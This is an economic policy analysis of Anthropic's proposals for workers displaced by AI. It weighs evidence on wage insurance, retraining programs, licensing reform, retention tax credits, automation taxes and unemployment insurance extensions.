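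The savings are harder to predict on this scale. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for the old program, and employers did not know who they were. If most job applicants had wage insurance, employers might offer lower pay and so keep part of the subsidy for themselves. Hyman and colleagues warn that they did not account for such effects when they estimated that the program pays for itself.

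### When pay falls everywhere or jobs run out

Wage insurance is designed for workers who can eventually earn more again. Suppose AI lowers accountants' pay from $80,000 to $60,000. A laid-off accountant who finds another accounting job could collect payments for two years, but would still earn $60,000 after the payments ended. A colleague who accepted the same pay cut to avoid being laid off would get nothing.

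In the version of Anthropic's extreme scenario where pay adjusts immediately, cognitive workers lose about two-fifths of their expected pay but few people are unemployed. Most of the losses would fall on people who had never been displaced, so wage insurance would not cover them. The government could extend the payments to people who stay in their jobs, but then firms and their staff could agree on pay cuts at public expense.

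A shortage of jobs is a more serious problem, because workers receive no payment until an employer hires them. Even in the US study, about one in five of the ineligible workers found no job within four years, and eligibility did not significantly change that share. Wage insurance seems to have helped people who would have found work anyway to find it sooner. The benefits were similar in counties with high and low unemployment, which is encouraging for an ordinary recession. But when a small group of workers searches harder in a weak labor market, they may get jobs that others would have taken. If everyone searches harder and the number of openings stays the same, total employment does not rise.

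The economist Ioana Marinescu makes a similar distinction in *Resilient by Design* (2025). Her package for workers displaced by AI would include wage insurance, retraining and longer unemployment benefits. If joblessness became widespread and persistent, she would shift the emphasis from insurance to an income guarantee. Even the more generous wage insurance that Anthropic wants in Tier 3 would not help someone who gets no job offers.

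## Retraining workers and matching them to jobs

To help displaced workers get job offers, Anthropic also proposes training grants, job matching and licensing reform in Tier 1, and support for hard-hit sectors in Tier 2.

The training grants have the strongest supporting evidence, but it comes from small programs that selected their students and mostly served low-income people. Larger public programs have had much smaller effects.

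### Ordinary public retraining

The National JTPA Study tested the main federal training program of the 1980s, which served poor adults and out-of-school youths under the Job Training Partnership Act. Between November 1987 and September 1989, over 20,000 eligible people applied in the study's 16 areas. Researchers chose at random who could enroll and who had to wait 18 months. Training lasted three to four months and cost about $2,400 per participant.

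*Job Training Partnership Act* (1996), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, used Social Security earnings records to follow both groups for five years. Adults who could enroll earned about $300 to $600 a year more than those who had to wait, but by the fifth year the difference was no longer statistically significant for men or women. GAO detected no gains in any year for people aged 16 to 21. The Labor Department objected that GAO's conclusions were too negative, with some justification, because the adults' gains over five years add up to roughly $1,500 to $2,800, about as much as the training cost. The program may well have paid for itself, but a few hundred dollars a year would not make up for the loss of an office job.

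Congress replaced the program in 1998 with the Workforce Investment Act, which was tested more strictly in the Gold Standard Evaluation. Schochet and McConnell's *Impacts of Training and Intensive Services* describes how researchers picked 28 local areas at random and assigned over 34,000 job seekers to three groups. One group could use only the basic services open to everyone, another also got intensive services such as career counseling, and the third could get training as well. Most people joined the study in 2012, when unemployment averaged about 8%, so conditions were closer to Anthropic's Tier 2 than they are today.

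*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues, 2015) found that the intensive services were effective, and Anthropic describes their effect on earnings as modest. Even a modest effect is a good result for so little extra help. Over 30 months, people who could use the intensive services averaged only 27 more minutes with a staff member than people limited to basic services, along with more workshops and skills assessments, according to the evaluation's final report for the U.S. Department of Labor (2018).

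According to the same report, funding for these services was at its lowest in more than a decade in 2012, when unemployment was still high. Some job centers closed, and many of the 28 areas ran out of training money at some point. A Tier 2 grant program with a fixed annual budget could also run short when unemployment is high, so its funding should rise automatically with unemployment.

Counseling is cheap and quick, but teaching new skills seems to have longer-lasting effects. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber (2018) compared evaluations from many countries and found that programs that build skills tend to produce more lasting earnings gains than those that concentrate on job search and early placement, as cited by Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*

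### Why some sector programs did better

Anthropic wants its grants to fund sectoral programs, which train people for particular jobs in one industry and work closely with employers there. Katz and colleagues reviewed four randomized evaluations of such programs, with 6,465 participants in total. Most participants had low incomes and no college degree.

| Evaluation | Target jobs | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest gain measured |
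|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (four providers) | IT, health care, manufacturing, transportation, environmental cleanup | 14% | 12% in year 6 |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three programs) | Computer repair, medical office work, construction, manufacturing | 29% | No later data |
| Year Up (ages 18 to 24) | IT, business and finance | 39% | 34% in year 5 |
| Project Quest | Health care, including nursing | Slightly negative, as most were still studying | 15% in year 11 |

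Applicants had to pass a screening to enter the lottery. WorkAdvance providers, for example, required reading and math skills at a sixth- to tenth-grade level, or a high school diploma, and attendance at interviews and information sessions. Because the comparison group had passed the same screening, motivation alone can't explain the difference in earnings. But screening probably makes the training work better, since people who pass are more likely to be able to use it. It also gives employers a reason to consider applicants they would normally reject, because the provider has already checked them.

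Ties to employers also help program staff learn which skills local firms need, recommend their graduates, and sort out problems after a graduate starts work. These programs can help make up for a shortage of training in widely useful skills. An employer who pays for such training may lose the worker to a rival, so employers provide less of it than would be worthwhile for the industry as a whole.

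Contacts and placement do not seem to be enough without training. Two WorkAdvance providers initially tried to place about half of their participants in jobs before training them, but found the results disappointing and soon trained almost everyone first. Later participants had somewhat larger earnings gains, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants were not randomly assigned to the two approaches.

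How much training raises pay depends heavily on the industry. At Per Scholas, a WorkAdvance provider in New York that taught IT skills, earnings rose by 26% in the second year. St. Nick's Alliance, also in New York, trained people for pest control and environmental cleanup. It moved many of them into those fields but barely raised their pay, probably because the jobs paid no better than those they would have found anyway. The programs generally raised earnings by getting people into better-paid jobs. WorkAdvance raised employment by about five percentage points in the second year. That effect had disappeared by the fifth or sixth year, but the gain in earnings remained.

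Later trials had mixed results. A manufacturing program in Illinois raised earnings by 28% in the second year, but three health care programs with six to eight months of training produced no detectable gain within three years. Katz and colleagues point out that those three programs gave people barely more training than they would have found elsewhere, and seem to have prepared them for lower-paid jobs than Project Quest did. A grant should therefore depend on graduates' earnings as well as on whether a program has employer partners.

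Employers should not entirely control the content of training, either. In a randomized trial in Uganda, which Katz and colleagues also cite, vocational training that led to a recognized certificate had more lasting effects on earnings than training of the same length inside a firm. This result favors Anthropic's June proposal over the October idea of paying employers to create trainee positions, unless those trainees earn a qualification that other firms recognize.

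### Training for jobs that AI may also change

None of these trials tested retraining for people who had lost their jobs to AI. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It compared people in federally funded training from 2012 to 2024 with similar job seekers who got only help with their job search. Before 2020, training raised the pay of people from occupations highly exposed to AI by about $1,000 a quarter. By 2022–2024 the gain had grown to about $3,000, mainly because trainees moved into less exposed work.

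The result is encouraging but probably overstates the benefit of training. A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, about twice the average gain at Per Scholas, the most successful WorkAdvance provider. Hyman and colleagues compared trainees with similar people rather than assigning training at random, so part of the difference may reflect who chose to train. According to the abstract of an earlier version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), the gains came from the most recent years, when worker shortages were most severe, so training may be worth much less at 10% unemployment.

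The earlier version also reported that people from exposed occupations who trained for AI-intensive work gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. This raises a concern about sectoral programs, because the largest gains in the randomized trials came from IT, business and finance, which are now among the fields most exposed to AI. A provider that chose its courses by "strong current demand", as the framework suggests, could train people for jobs that AI takes over soon after they graduate.

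How much this matters depends on how quickly the training pays for itself. Per Scholas cost about $4,500 more per person than the services the comparison group used, and it raised earnings by about $28,700 over five years. At that average rate, it breaks even in less than a year. Year Up cost about $23,100 and produced benefits of about $38,500 over five years, so it breaks even in about three years. Project Quest, whose students spend one to three years at community college, probably takes until the ninth year.

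Short courses are a safer investment than long ones when nobody knows which jobs will last, but some of the work that looks most resistant to AI, such as nursing, takes the longest to learn. Training providers can reduce the risk by updating their courses. Per Scholas taught computer repair in the early 2000s and a wider range of IT skills a decade later, and it raised its trainees' earnings substantially both times. However, providers may have less than a decade to adjust to AI.

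Neither the study by Hyman and colleagues nor the WorkAdvance study shows that office professionals can retrain without a large cut in pay. The exposed workers in the Hyman study were often customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, according to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025). The WorkAdvance comparison group worked in occupations that paid about $25,000 a year on average. A course that moves such workers into a $40,000 job is a success, but the same job would halve the pay of an accountant who used to earn $80,000. Retraining might still be the accountant's best option, and wage insurance could cover some of the loss for a while.

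### Growing the programs quickly

Most of the providers in these trials were small. Apart from Year Up, each had a sample of about 300 to 700 people, including the comparison group. To serve hundreds of thousands, they would have to find new teachers, counselors and employers, and probably accept applicants who would fail today's screening. Katz and colleagues consider it an open question whether the model would work with weaker entry requirements. Year Up has expanded nationally and kept its large effects, but it did so over many years and still selects its students carefully.

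As with wage insurance, some of the gains may come from participants taking jobs that other job seekers would have gotten, and an ordinary trial would not detect this. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) tested for this in France by randomizing job search help across both places and people, so they could compare unassisted job seekers in places with the program to job seekers in places without it. They found that much of the benefit to participants came from displacing other job seekers where unemployment was high, but found no such effect where it was low.

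Katz and colleagues think the problem is smaller for sectoral programs, because they train people for growing fields and because new skills can raise output. That is plausible while unemployment is around 4%. At 10%, the number of openings would matter more, and training could mostly change who gets hired.

*A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund*, which Anthropic published on July 22, 2026, suggests a large-scale "fire drill" that might answer some of these questions. Selected programs would expand rapidly for job seekers in one state. The aim would be to learn before a major disruption how well the programs would cope with it. The agenda describes the drill only briefly, and how much anyone could learn from it would depend on the details.

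If every job seeker in the state could join at once, researchers would have to use other states for comparison, and they couldn't easily separate the program's effects from other local changes. A better design, modeled on the French study, would randomly assign some towns to offer places to most job seekers and others to only a few. Researchers would track both participants and nonparticipants. Relaxing the entry requirements in some towns would show how much the results depend on screening.

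The budget also limits what the drill could show. Anthropic plans to fund mostly projects of $5 million to $30 million, though it may go higher. At WorkAdvance's cost of about $4,500 to $7,500 per person, $30 million would train roughly 4,000 to 6,700 people. That many trainees would strain providers in a few towns, but probably not across a whole state. A drill held while jobs are plentiful would test how fast programs can grow, but not whether employers would hire the graduates in a slump.

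### Job matching and licenses

Anthropic wants investment in AI-powered platforms that match people to jobs by their skills, and in digital records and "skills wallets" that workers can use to show employers what they have learned. It cites Michèle Belot and colleagues (2019), who tested online advice for job seekers; Luc Behaghel and colleagues (2025), who ran a large experiment with software that recommends jobs; and Thomas Le Barbanchon and colleagues (2023), who used evidence from 59 million personalized recommendations. Anthropic sums up the results as "modest effects on reemployment". Matching is cheaper than training, so even small effects could make it worthwhile.

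The modest effects are not surprising, because a recommendation helps only if it leads someone to a suitable vacancy they would have missed, and it creates no new vacancies. Software could even make the search harder by directing hundreds of people to the same job. Digital records may help graduates or self-taught workers who cannot easily prove their skills, but they do little for people whose skills AI has made less valuable. Those people need new skills or credentials to record. At Per Scholas, 54% of the people offered training gained a relevant credential, compared with 8% of the comparison group.

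Licensing rules can stop a worker from taking a job even when an employer wants to hire them. According to government figures that Anthropic cites, about 24% of US workers hold a license or certification, although only a license is legally required to do the work. The framework relies on *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in US States*, by Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023), which Anthropic reads as showing that licensing requirements reduce employment and raise prices without a corresponding net gain in welfare.

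The proposed federal money would go to states that recognize licenses from other states or shorten the path to qualification. States would not have to loosen the rules on what licensed workers may do or who supervises them. Recognition would let a nurse from Texas take a job in Ohio, but it would not help a laid-off accountant who wants to become a nurse. A shorter path matters more to people changing occupations, because each month of required training is usually a month without full pay.

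Shortening the path to a license is also riskier, since some of the requirements protect patients and customers. States could start by easing requirements that have little to do with safety or competence. License holders would face more competition and perhaps lower pay, so many of them would probably resist.

### Support for hard-hit sectors

The measures in the Tier 2 package (longer income support, subsidized retraining, and help with job search and moving) depend on one another. The usual 26 weeks of unemployment benefits are long enough for many short courses but not for a year at Year Up or a nursing qualification. According to a commentary on the 1990s in Fortune (2026), some people's Trade Adjustment Assistance benefits expired before their retraining ended, and many others got no support because of insufficient funds or bureaucratic barriers. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past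 trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) includes speed among its principles for a better program. Income support should start quickly and last as long as the retraining it supports.

The government could avoid investigating every layoff by listing the qualifying occupations in advance. The Century Foundation, a think tank, has proposed using such a list to certify job losses from automation. Manning (2025), in *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, similarly suggests targeting high-risk occupations and expanding the program as data on automation and job changes come in.

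A list of occupations exposed to AI would include many workers who could manage without much help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, by Manning and Aguirre, rates 300 occupations by how well their workers could cope with changing jobs. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. The other 10.8 million might need help most. Giving them priority would make a limited budget go further, although an occupation's rating will be wrong for some individuals, such as a professional with large debts.

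Help with moving may do less than the other parts of the package. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it, according to the Niskanen Center's *We know how to prepare for the AI shock*. Yet displaced workers rarely moved to where the jobs were, according to the Fortune commentary. Most stayed and took lower-paid service work or left the labor force. Moving costs are only one obstacle for someone with a family or a house that is hard to sell. Office jobs are also less concentrated in single-industry towns than factory jobs were, so many workers displaced by AI may not need to move if other employers nearby are hiring.

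The most concrete plan for such a program is Automation Adjustment Assistance, which Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined. According to Anthropic's October 2025 list of ideas, they suggest starting with about $700 million a year, similar to the old trade program's funding, and adjusting the amount to the pace of displacement. If AI displaced 1 million workers in a year, $700 million would come to $700 each, or about three days of median full-time pay. The table shows how many people the same budget could cover if each got more help.

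| Help per person | Cost per person | People covered by $700 million | Cost for 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the budget | $700 | 1 million | $0.7 billion |
| A short IT course like the one at Per Scholas | $4,459 | 157,000 | $4.5 billion |
| 26 more weeks of benefits at half the median wage | $15,600 | 45,000 | $15.6 billion |
| A year-long program like Year Up | $23,135 | 30,000 | $23.1 billion |

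The training costs come from past evaluations and exclude any living allowance beyond what those programs paid, so a new program would probably cost more. But not everyone would enroll. If one in ten displaced workers did, the budget would provide $7,000 for each, enough for a short course but not for much income support. The initial sum could therefore pay for a useful program while displacement is low. Giving 1 million people both a short course and another 26 weeks of benefits would cost about $20 billion, almost thirty times the initial sum. Mittal and Manning suggest that a tax on AI revenue at the most valuable companies could pay for a larger program.

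## Keeping people employed and slowing the pace of displacement

Anthropic also wants to prevent some job losses and delay others, through the Tier 1 retention tax credit and, in a severe disruption, by having the government control how fast workers are displaced. To earn the credit, a company that adopts AI would have to move its workers into "substantially different roles".

The commitment to slow displacement is the vaguer of the two. It is missing from the framework's Tier 2 list, and Anthropic names no regulation that it would support. The web page presenting the proposals includes the commitment in the 10% scenario, but only if AI becomes a general substitute for human labor, and the only tool it mentions is incentives for firms. Anthropic doesn't specify in either text what a law would require firms to do.

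The economic framework concerns how fast employers replace people, including with models already on sale. This is separate from Amodei's calls in the autumn of 2026 to slow AI development for safety, which concern how fast developers build more powerful models. Firms could keep replacing workers during a pause in development, and a government could slow layoffs while developers kept training stronger models.

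### Why slow down something that raises output

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) studies workers who can't quickly leave an occupation that machines are taking over. Once a machine can do the work, its cost limits what employers will pay a person. If a worker costs $30 an hour and a machine does the same work for $24, the wage falls to $24 for everyone still in the job. A 10% tax on the machine raises its cost, and therefore the wage, to $26.40. As people move to other work, the tax protects fewer of them, so the government can phase it out.

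The market failure here is that workers can't insure themselves against the automation of their occupation. Ordinary benefit programs can't easily single out the people automation hurts. If the government could identify those people and pay them directly, it would not need the tax.

Lehr and Restrepo applied the model to US clerical, sales, production and transport jobs from 1985. Only about 2.7% of workers a year moved out of the disrupted jobs, so about three-quarters would still be there after ten years, leaving retirements aside. The best policy would have taxed automation technology at 7.5–10% for the first decade, then lowered the tax over 25 years or more. It would have turned a welfare loss of 1–3% for the disrupted workers into a gain of up to 1%.

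Slower technological progress brought no gain in the same calculations. A small tax sacrifices little output because it deters firms only from using machines that would barely have saved them money, whereas slower progress makes every machine less productive. On this evidence, a slowdown in AI development would need to be justified by safety rather than by protecting jobs.

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) argues that automation can be too fast even if society doesn't care about inequality. Displaced workers expect to earn more once they find new work, but they can't borrow enough to get by until then, so income in the first few years is especially valuable to them. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate, because they weigh present against future profits at the market interest rate. As a result, they automate too much too early.

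In Beraja and Zorzi's model of the US economy, the best policy is a tax on automation that makes half of the automation take 22 years to complete instead of 16. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, other workers lose 0.19%, and new generations lose 0.08%. Overall welfare rises by 0.20%. The working paper (Beraja and Zorzi 2022) had put the overall gain at 4%, twenty times as much. Both versions favor some slowing, but a result that changes this much between them is a weak basis for choosing a tax rate.

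The published paper also calculates that, to help the same workers with money, the government would have to give the average worker in an automated occupation about $20,000 in wage supplements. For the 15 million people Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace over ten years, that would come to $300 billion. The full cost would be higher, because the supplements would go to everyone in an automated occupation, including people who kept their jobs.

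*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) focuses more on the kind of technology than on its speed. Suppose an innovation adds $30 to an owner's income and takes $20 from a worker's. Output rises by $10, so the market adopts it. If the owner compensated the worker, both could be better off. But if compensation is impossible and a dollar is worth twice as much to the worker, the $20 loss counts as $40, which outweighs the owner's $30 gain. A government that can't arrange compensation should therefore favor technology that raises the demand for labor. The market failure is again the lack of a good way to compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2020), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the market outcome is otherwise efficient in the basic model.

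The 2026 version gives no headline tax rate, but it finds that steering is worth more where the safety net works badly. US unemployment insurance fits that description for young workers. The paper also finds that the value of steering rises at first as technology makes labor less valuable, but falls beyond a critical point, after which the government should rely more on redistribution. This supports Anthropic's decision to consider slowing displacement in Tier 2 and concentrate on income support in Tier 3, although no one knows what unemployment rate would mark the critical point.

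### Why one firm will not slow down alone

The risk of losing business to rivals is not the only reason to bind every firm. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that all of them may end up worse off if they automate freely, since displaced workers are also customers. In their model, replacing a worker on one task saves a firm *s* and reduces customers' spending by *ℓ*. With *N* equal firms, each one bears only *ℓ*/*N* of that loss. If *k* measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate, then

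- share of tasks each firm automates = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) ÷ *k*
- share that would maximize the firms' joint profits = (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k*

Suppose a task costs $100 with a worker and $30 with AI, so the saving *s* is $70. Displaced workers replace 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of what they earn on the industry's products, so the industry's lost sales *ℓ* are ½ × 70% × $100 = $35. With ten firms, the firm that automates the task loses only $3.50 of its own sales. Its net gain is $66.50, while the firms' joint gain is $35, so they automate 1.9 times as much as would be best for them jointly (66.5 ÷ 35). A tax of $31.50 per automated task, equal to the sales the other firms lose, would correct this, but a voluntary agreement would not, because each firm profits from breaking it whatever the others do.

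These parameters are illustrative, not estimates. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and it has no central bank to cut interest rates when spending falls. The argument for binding rules is persuasive, but the size of the problem is very uncertain.

Anthropic asks companies adopting AI to voluntarily build training into the rollout, decide in advance how to use the time AI frees up, retrain and redeploy people as roles change, and redesign early-career jobs around AI. Some firms will find this profitable. For example, a firm with more customers than it can serve can use AI to produce more with the same staff, and Anthropic says it provides training and tools to help its business customers do so. But voluntary action has limits, because a firm with no extra demand has much less reason to keep people it doesn't need. Anthropic accepts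 that voluntary action can't replace government rules.

Redesigning early-career jobs is the most useful item on the list, because the payroll evidence points to weaker hiring of young people. It is also the item a single firm has the least incentive to act on, since a junior employee it has trained can leave for a rival.

### What the theory implies for the two measures

Anthropic cites papers by Lehr and Restrepo and by Beraja and Zorzi in support of the retention credit, but both study a tax on automation. Paying firms to leave tasks with people would affect their choices similarly, though it would cost the government money instead of raising it. The proposed credit, however, pays firms that do adopt AI, provided they find other work for the affected employees. It could speed up automation by helping to cover redeployment costs that had made some firms hesitate. The credit may still be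 worthwhile if it moves people into useful work without unemployment in between, but neither paper tests that.

In both models, the tax also starts earlier, when the technology arrives, and has most of its effect in the first decade. Anthropic would wait until unemployment reached about 10%, by which time many of the people a slower pace could have helped would already have lost their jobs. Waiting avoids slowing a technology that turns out to displace few people. But a government could pass the law in advance and have it take effect when displaced workers were taking unusually long to find new jobs, which is closer to the problem in both models.

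A tax of 5–10% may also be too small to slow the adoption of AI. If AI does work for $95 that a person does for $100, a 10% tax raises its cost to $104.50 and the person keeps the job. If AI does the same work for $30, the tax raises its cost only to $33, and the employer still has a strong reason to automate. Lehr and Restrepo assumed that automating routine jobs eventually cut costs by about 30%. If AI cuts costs by much more, slowing its adoption could require a much higher tax.

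### Short-time work in Italy

The best evidence on paying firms to keep workers comes from short-time work, in which the government pays employees for hours their firm no longer needs. Giupponi and Landais (2022), in *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions*, studied the Italian program during and after the 2008 financial crisis. The program replaced about 80% of the pay for lost hours, up to a cap, usually for a year. Firms paid a fee of only 3–4.5% of the subsidy. They had to submit a recovery plan, but the ministry approved 99.99% of applications. Workers didn't have to train or look for another job.

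Some firms could not use the program because of their size or an administrative code from the 1970s, which gave the researchers a comparison group. Firms that used it cut hours per employee by about 40% and kept roughly 40% more employees than they otherwise would have. The researchers estimate that Italian unemployment would have been almost two percentage points higher during the recession without the program.

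The program also kept workers in failing firms. Firms in the least productive quarter before the crisis were almost four times as likely to use it as firms in the most productive quarter. Three years later, workers from the weak firms were no better off than people similar firms had laid off, while those from productive firms were doing significantly better. Nearby firms outside the program hired fewer people. Productivity across the economy would have been about 2% higher without the subsidy.

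The Italian slump lasted longer than the program was designed for. Short-time work suits a temporary fall in demand, when a firm will soon need its staff again. If AI has taken over the work permanently, the worker's lost hours will not return. This is a good reason for Anthropic to require a different role, though a firm with poor prospects may have no useful role to offer. According to Bocconi University, Giupponi and Landais recommend that firms contribute more, because a firm that pays part of the cost is more likely to want the worker back. A retention credit could likewise cover only part of the cost of retraining and redeployment.

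The US already has short-time work programs on a small scale. Twenty-six states ran them in 2020, though hardly anyone used them. Anthropic does not propose expanding them, but they could be useful early in a downturn, when it is still unclear whether the lost work will return.

### Paying for jobs that were never at risk

The pandemic Employee Retention Credit shows how a US tax credit for keeping workers can go wrong. It gave businesses up to $26,000 per employee if they had lost revenue or had to suspend operations under a government order. Promoters, who took a share of the money, persuaded many ineligible firms to apply. The IRS stopped processing new claims in September 2023. In a review the following year, it found that 10–20% of claims showed clear signs of error and another 60–70% carried an unacceptable level of risk. Anthropic acknowledges the problem, citing an article by Joyce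 Beebe (2023) on "widespread fraud" in the program.

Even honest claims could waste money. Firms could apply years after paying the wages, and a claim filed in 2023 was very unlikely to have saved a job in 2021. Firms also didn't have to show that they would otherwise have laid anyone off.

That second problem would also affect Anthropic's credit. The cost of each job saved is the credit divided by the share of subsidized jobs that would otherwise have disappeared. The table assumes a credit of $10,000 a year for two years.

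| Share of subsidized jobs that would have disappeared | Cost per job saved |
|---|---|
| All | $20,000 |
| One in two | $40,000 |
| One in five | $100,000 |
| One in twenty | $400,000 |

Goldman Sachs's forecast implies that AI will displace about 1% of workers a year and change the work of many more. Most people who move into a new role when their firm adopts AI would probably have kept a job there anyway, so a credit open to all of them could end up near the bottom of the table. The government could limit it to occupations where employment is already falling, but the credit would then miss firms about to make the first cuts.

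A "substantially different" role is also hard to define. An employer could rename a customer service agent an "AI support specialist" and change nothing else. The government could require a move to another occupation in its official classification, but payroll tax forms don't record occupations, and employers would be classifying their own staff. A recognized training certificate would be easier to check, but requiring one would exclude some real changes of role that people can learn on the job.

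The government must also decide whether to count individual workers or total staff. If it counts individuals, a firm could redeploy ten people, lay off fifty and still collect ten credits. If it counts total staff, a growing firm could qualify without changing its plans. Neither rule helps people the firm never hired. A company could keep all its current employees, stop recruiting graduates and shrink as people retired, which resembles the pattern in the payroll data. The government could also make the credit conditional on maintaining entry-level hiring, or pay extra for it.

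Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks society should readily accept the inefficiencies of such policies because AI's productivity gains will probably cover them. That is a reasonable argument for accepting some waste, but not for a credit that costs $400,000 per job when a short IT course costs about $4,500.

### Designing a rule for every firm

A limit on layoffs meant to slow displacement would constrain a bank with 10,000 employees but not a new rival that had automated everything from the start. Amodei notes that teams of a few people are already building businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Treating all firms alike would therefore require regulating how much work they automate as well as how many people they lay off.

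A tax on automated tasks would slow displacement if the government could define those tasks. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites scholars who doubt that it can. Software that drafts letters may replace one secretary and make another more productive. South Korea avoided part of this problem by reducing a tax credit for investment in automation. The same review cites research suggesting that this may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. The US could start by removing its own tax advantages for automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best mix of taxes on labor and capital would raise employment by about 4%.

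*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) suggests that firms that replace their staff with AI could pay firms that use AI alongside people, which would need no public money. California already has a similar rule for carmakers, requiring those that sell too few electric vehicles to buy credits from those that sell more. In the paper's model, the payments work only while enough firms still use AI alongside people. After that, the best policy is to let automation proceed, which is another reason not to wait until unemployment is very high before acting.

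### The case against slowing

The most obvious cost of delaying AI is lost output. In the substantial scenario from Anthropic's economists, AI raises GDP by 8.3% by the start of 2030. Delaying that whole path by a year would lose a total of about 8% of a year's GDP by then, or about 32% in the extreme scenario. Nobody would receive this lost output, unlike the output transferred from one person to another when workers are compensated.

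Workers might even prefer faster investment. Kreamer (2025) found that temporarily lowering capital taxes and transfers during a period of automation is best for workers, though it improved their welfare by only 0.7%. The main defense of a modest tax is that it would lose far less than a general delay, because it would discourage only the least valuable uses. That defense doesn't apply to a ban or a strict cap, which could also stop very productive uses.

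Foreign competition is a harder problem. A US company could buy automated bookkeeping from a foreign supplier, and the American bookkeeper would lose the job anyway. A tax could apply to services sold in the US wherever the supplier was based, but online services are difficult to monitor. Foreign competition is less of a problem for work that people have to do in person, such as teaching a class or caring for a patient. But much of the work most exposed to AI, such as programming, is easy to trade across borders.

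Slowing displacement can also protect people with jobs while hurting those looking for one. The Italian program reduced hiring at other firms, and new generations are slightly worse off in Beraja and Zorzi's model. But the effect depends on the policy. A retention credit favors existing staff, while a tax on automating junior tasks could preserve openings for graduates.

The case for slowing AI adoption depends mostly on how quickly displaced workers can move into other work. Lehr and Restrepo also studied Colombia's rapid tariff cuts of 1990 and found that workers left the affected industries at about 3% a year. Cuts that fast would have made sense only if workers had left at about 20% a year. There is little reason to slow adoption if office workers displaced by AI can find good jobs in other occupations within months. If that takes them a decade, a temporary tax could help them, although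 direct payments would be better if the government could get them to the right people.

### Brakes and steers in the states

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), published 19 days after Anthropic's framework, divides responses to AI into four groups. Brakes slow automation without discouraging AI use overall. Steers influence employers' and workers' choices, for example toward AI that improves jobs. Buffers, such as unemployment insurance, reduce the harm to people who lose work. Shifts change the role of work, for example through a shorter working week or public ownership of some AI wealth. Anthropic's proposal to control the pace of displacement is a brake, and its retention credit is mainly a steer.

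Brookings would use all four together, while Anthropic would slow displacement only if disruption were severe. Some states have already acted. In 2025 Illinois prohibited using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. California law defines community college faculty as human. Bills in New York, Maine, Texas, Connecticut and other states would protect more occupations, including media workers, teachers and commercial truck drivers. New York legislators have also proposed taxing companies that replace workers with AI or denying them subsidies.

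Several of these laws are meant at least partly to protect the public. A patient may need a human therapist whether or not therapists are short of work, so the reason for the rule remains when unemployment falls. Such rules are also easier to enforce than a general limit on automation, because a state can check whether a licensed person is responsible for the service.

As a jobs policy, though, protecting one profession at a time tends to help groups with political influence. Under 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings found that workers in the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI after a long strike in 2023, but most customer service agents have no union to negotiate for them. A uniform federal rule would treat the two groups more equally. States that reserve work for licensed people could also adopt Anthropic's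 licensing reforms to give displaced workers a realistic chance of entering the protected professions.

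## Extending unemployment benefits

If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would extend unemployment insurance (UI) automatically in every state. It would also introduce basic needs relief. This matters because most unemployed Americans don't receive UI, so extending it wouldn't help them.

### Who gets benefits, how much and for how long

To qualify for UI, workers must have earned enough in covered jobs over a 12-month period, lost their job through no fault of their own, and be available for and seeking work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance: Legislative Issues in the 119th Congress* (2026). Regular UI reaches only about 3 in 10 jobless workers, said Andrew Stettner of The Century Foundation, whom Senator Michael Bennet's office quoted in 2025 in support of a reform bill. Many of the others could probably have claimed benefits. Equitable Growth's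 brief *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (July 2026) cites a government finding that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people did not apply in 2022. Some were unsure whether they qualified, and the complicated application put others off.

The average unemployment benefit was about $475 a week in the year to February 2026, roughly 40% of median full-time pay. State maximums matter most to the office workers AI may displace. Someone who earned $80,000 a year made about $1,540 a week. Massachusetts would pay half of that, $770, which is below its July 2025 maximum of $1,051. Mississippi would pay its maximum of $235, or 15% of the former wage.

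The length of benefits varies almost as much. Every state offered at least 26 weeks until 2011, the Congressional Research Service reported in 2019, but some have since cut back. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina now stop at 12 weeks, according to Equitable Growth, while Massachusetts pays for up to 30.

### An extension that switches itself off

Congress created the Extended Benefits program in 1970 to add weeks of benefits automatically in states with high unemployment. Its triggers use either the insured unemployment rate, which counts people claiming regular benefits as a share of the workers the system covers, or the ordinary unemployment rate from the household survey. Both rates are averages over about three months.

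| Trigger | Rate needed | Look-back test | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required in every state | Insured rate of 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same period in the two previous years | 13 |
| Optional | Insured rate of 6% | None | 13 |
| Optional | Unemployment rate of 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same period of either previous year | 13 |
| Optional | Unemployment rate of 8% | Same as the row above | 20 |

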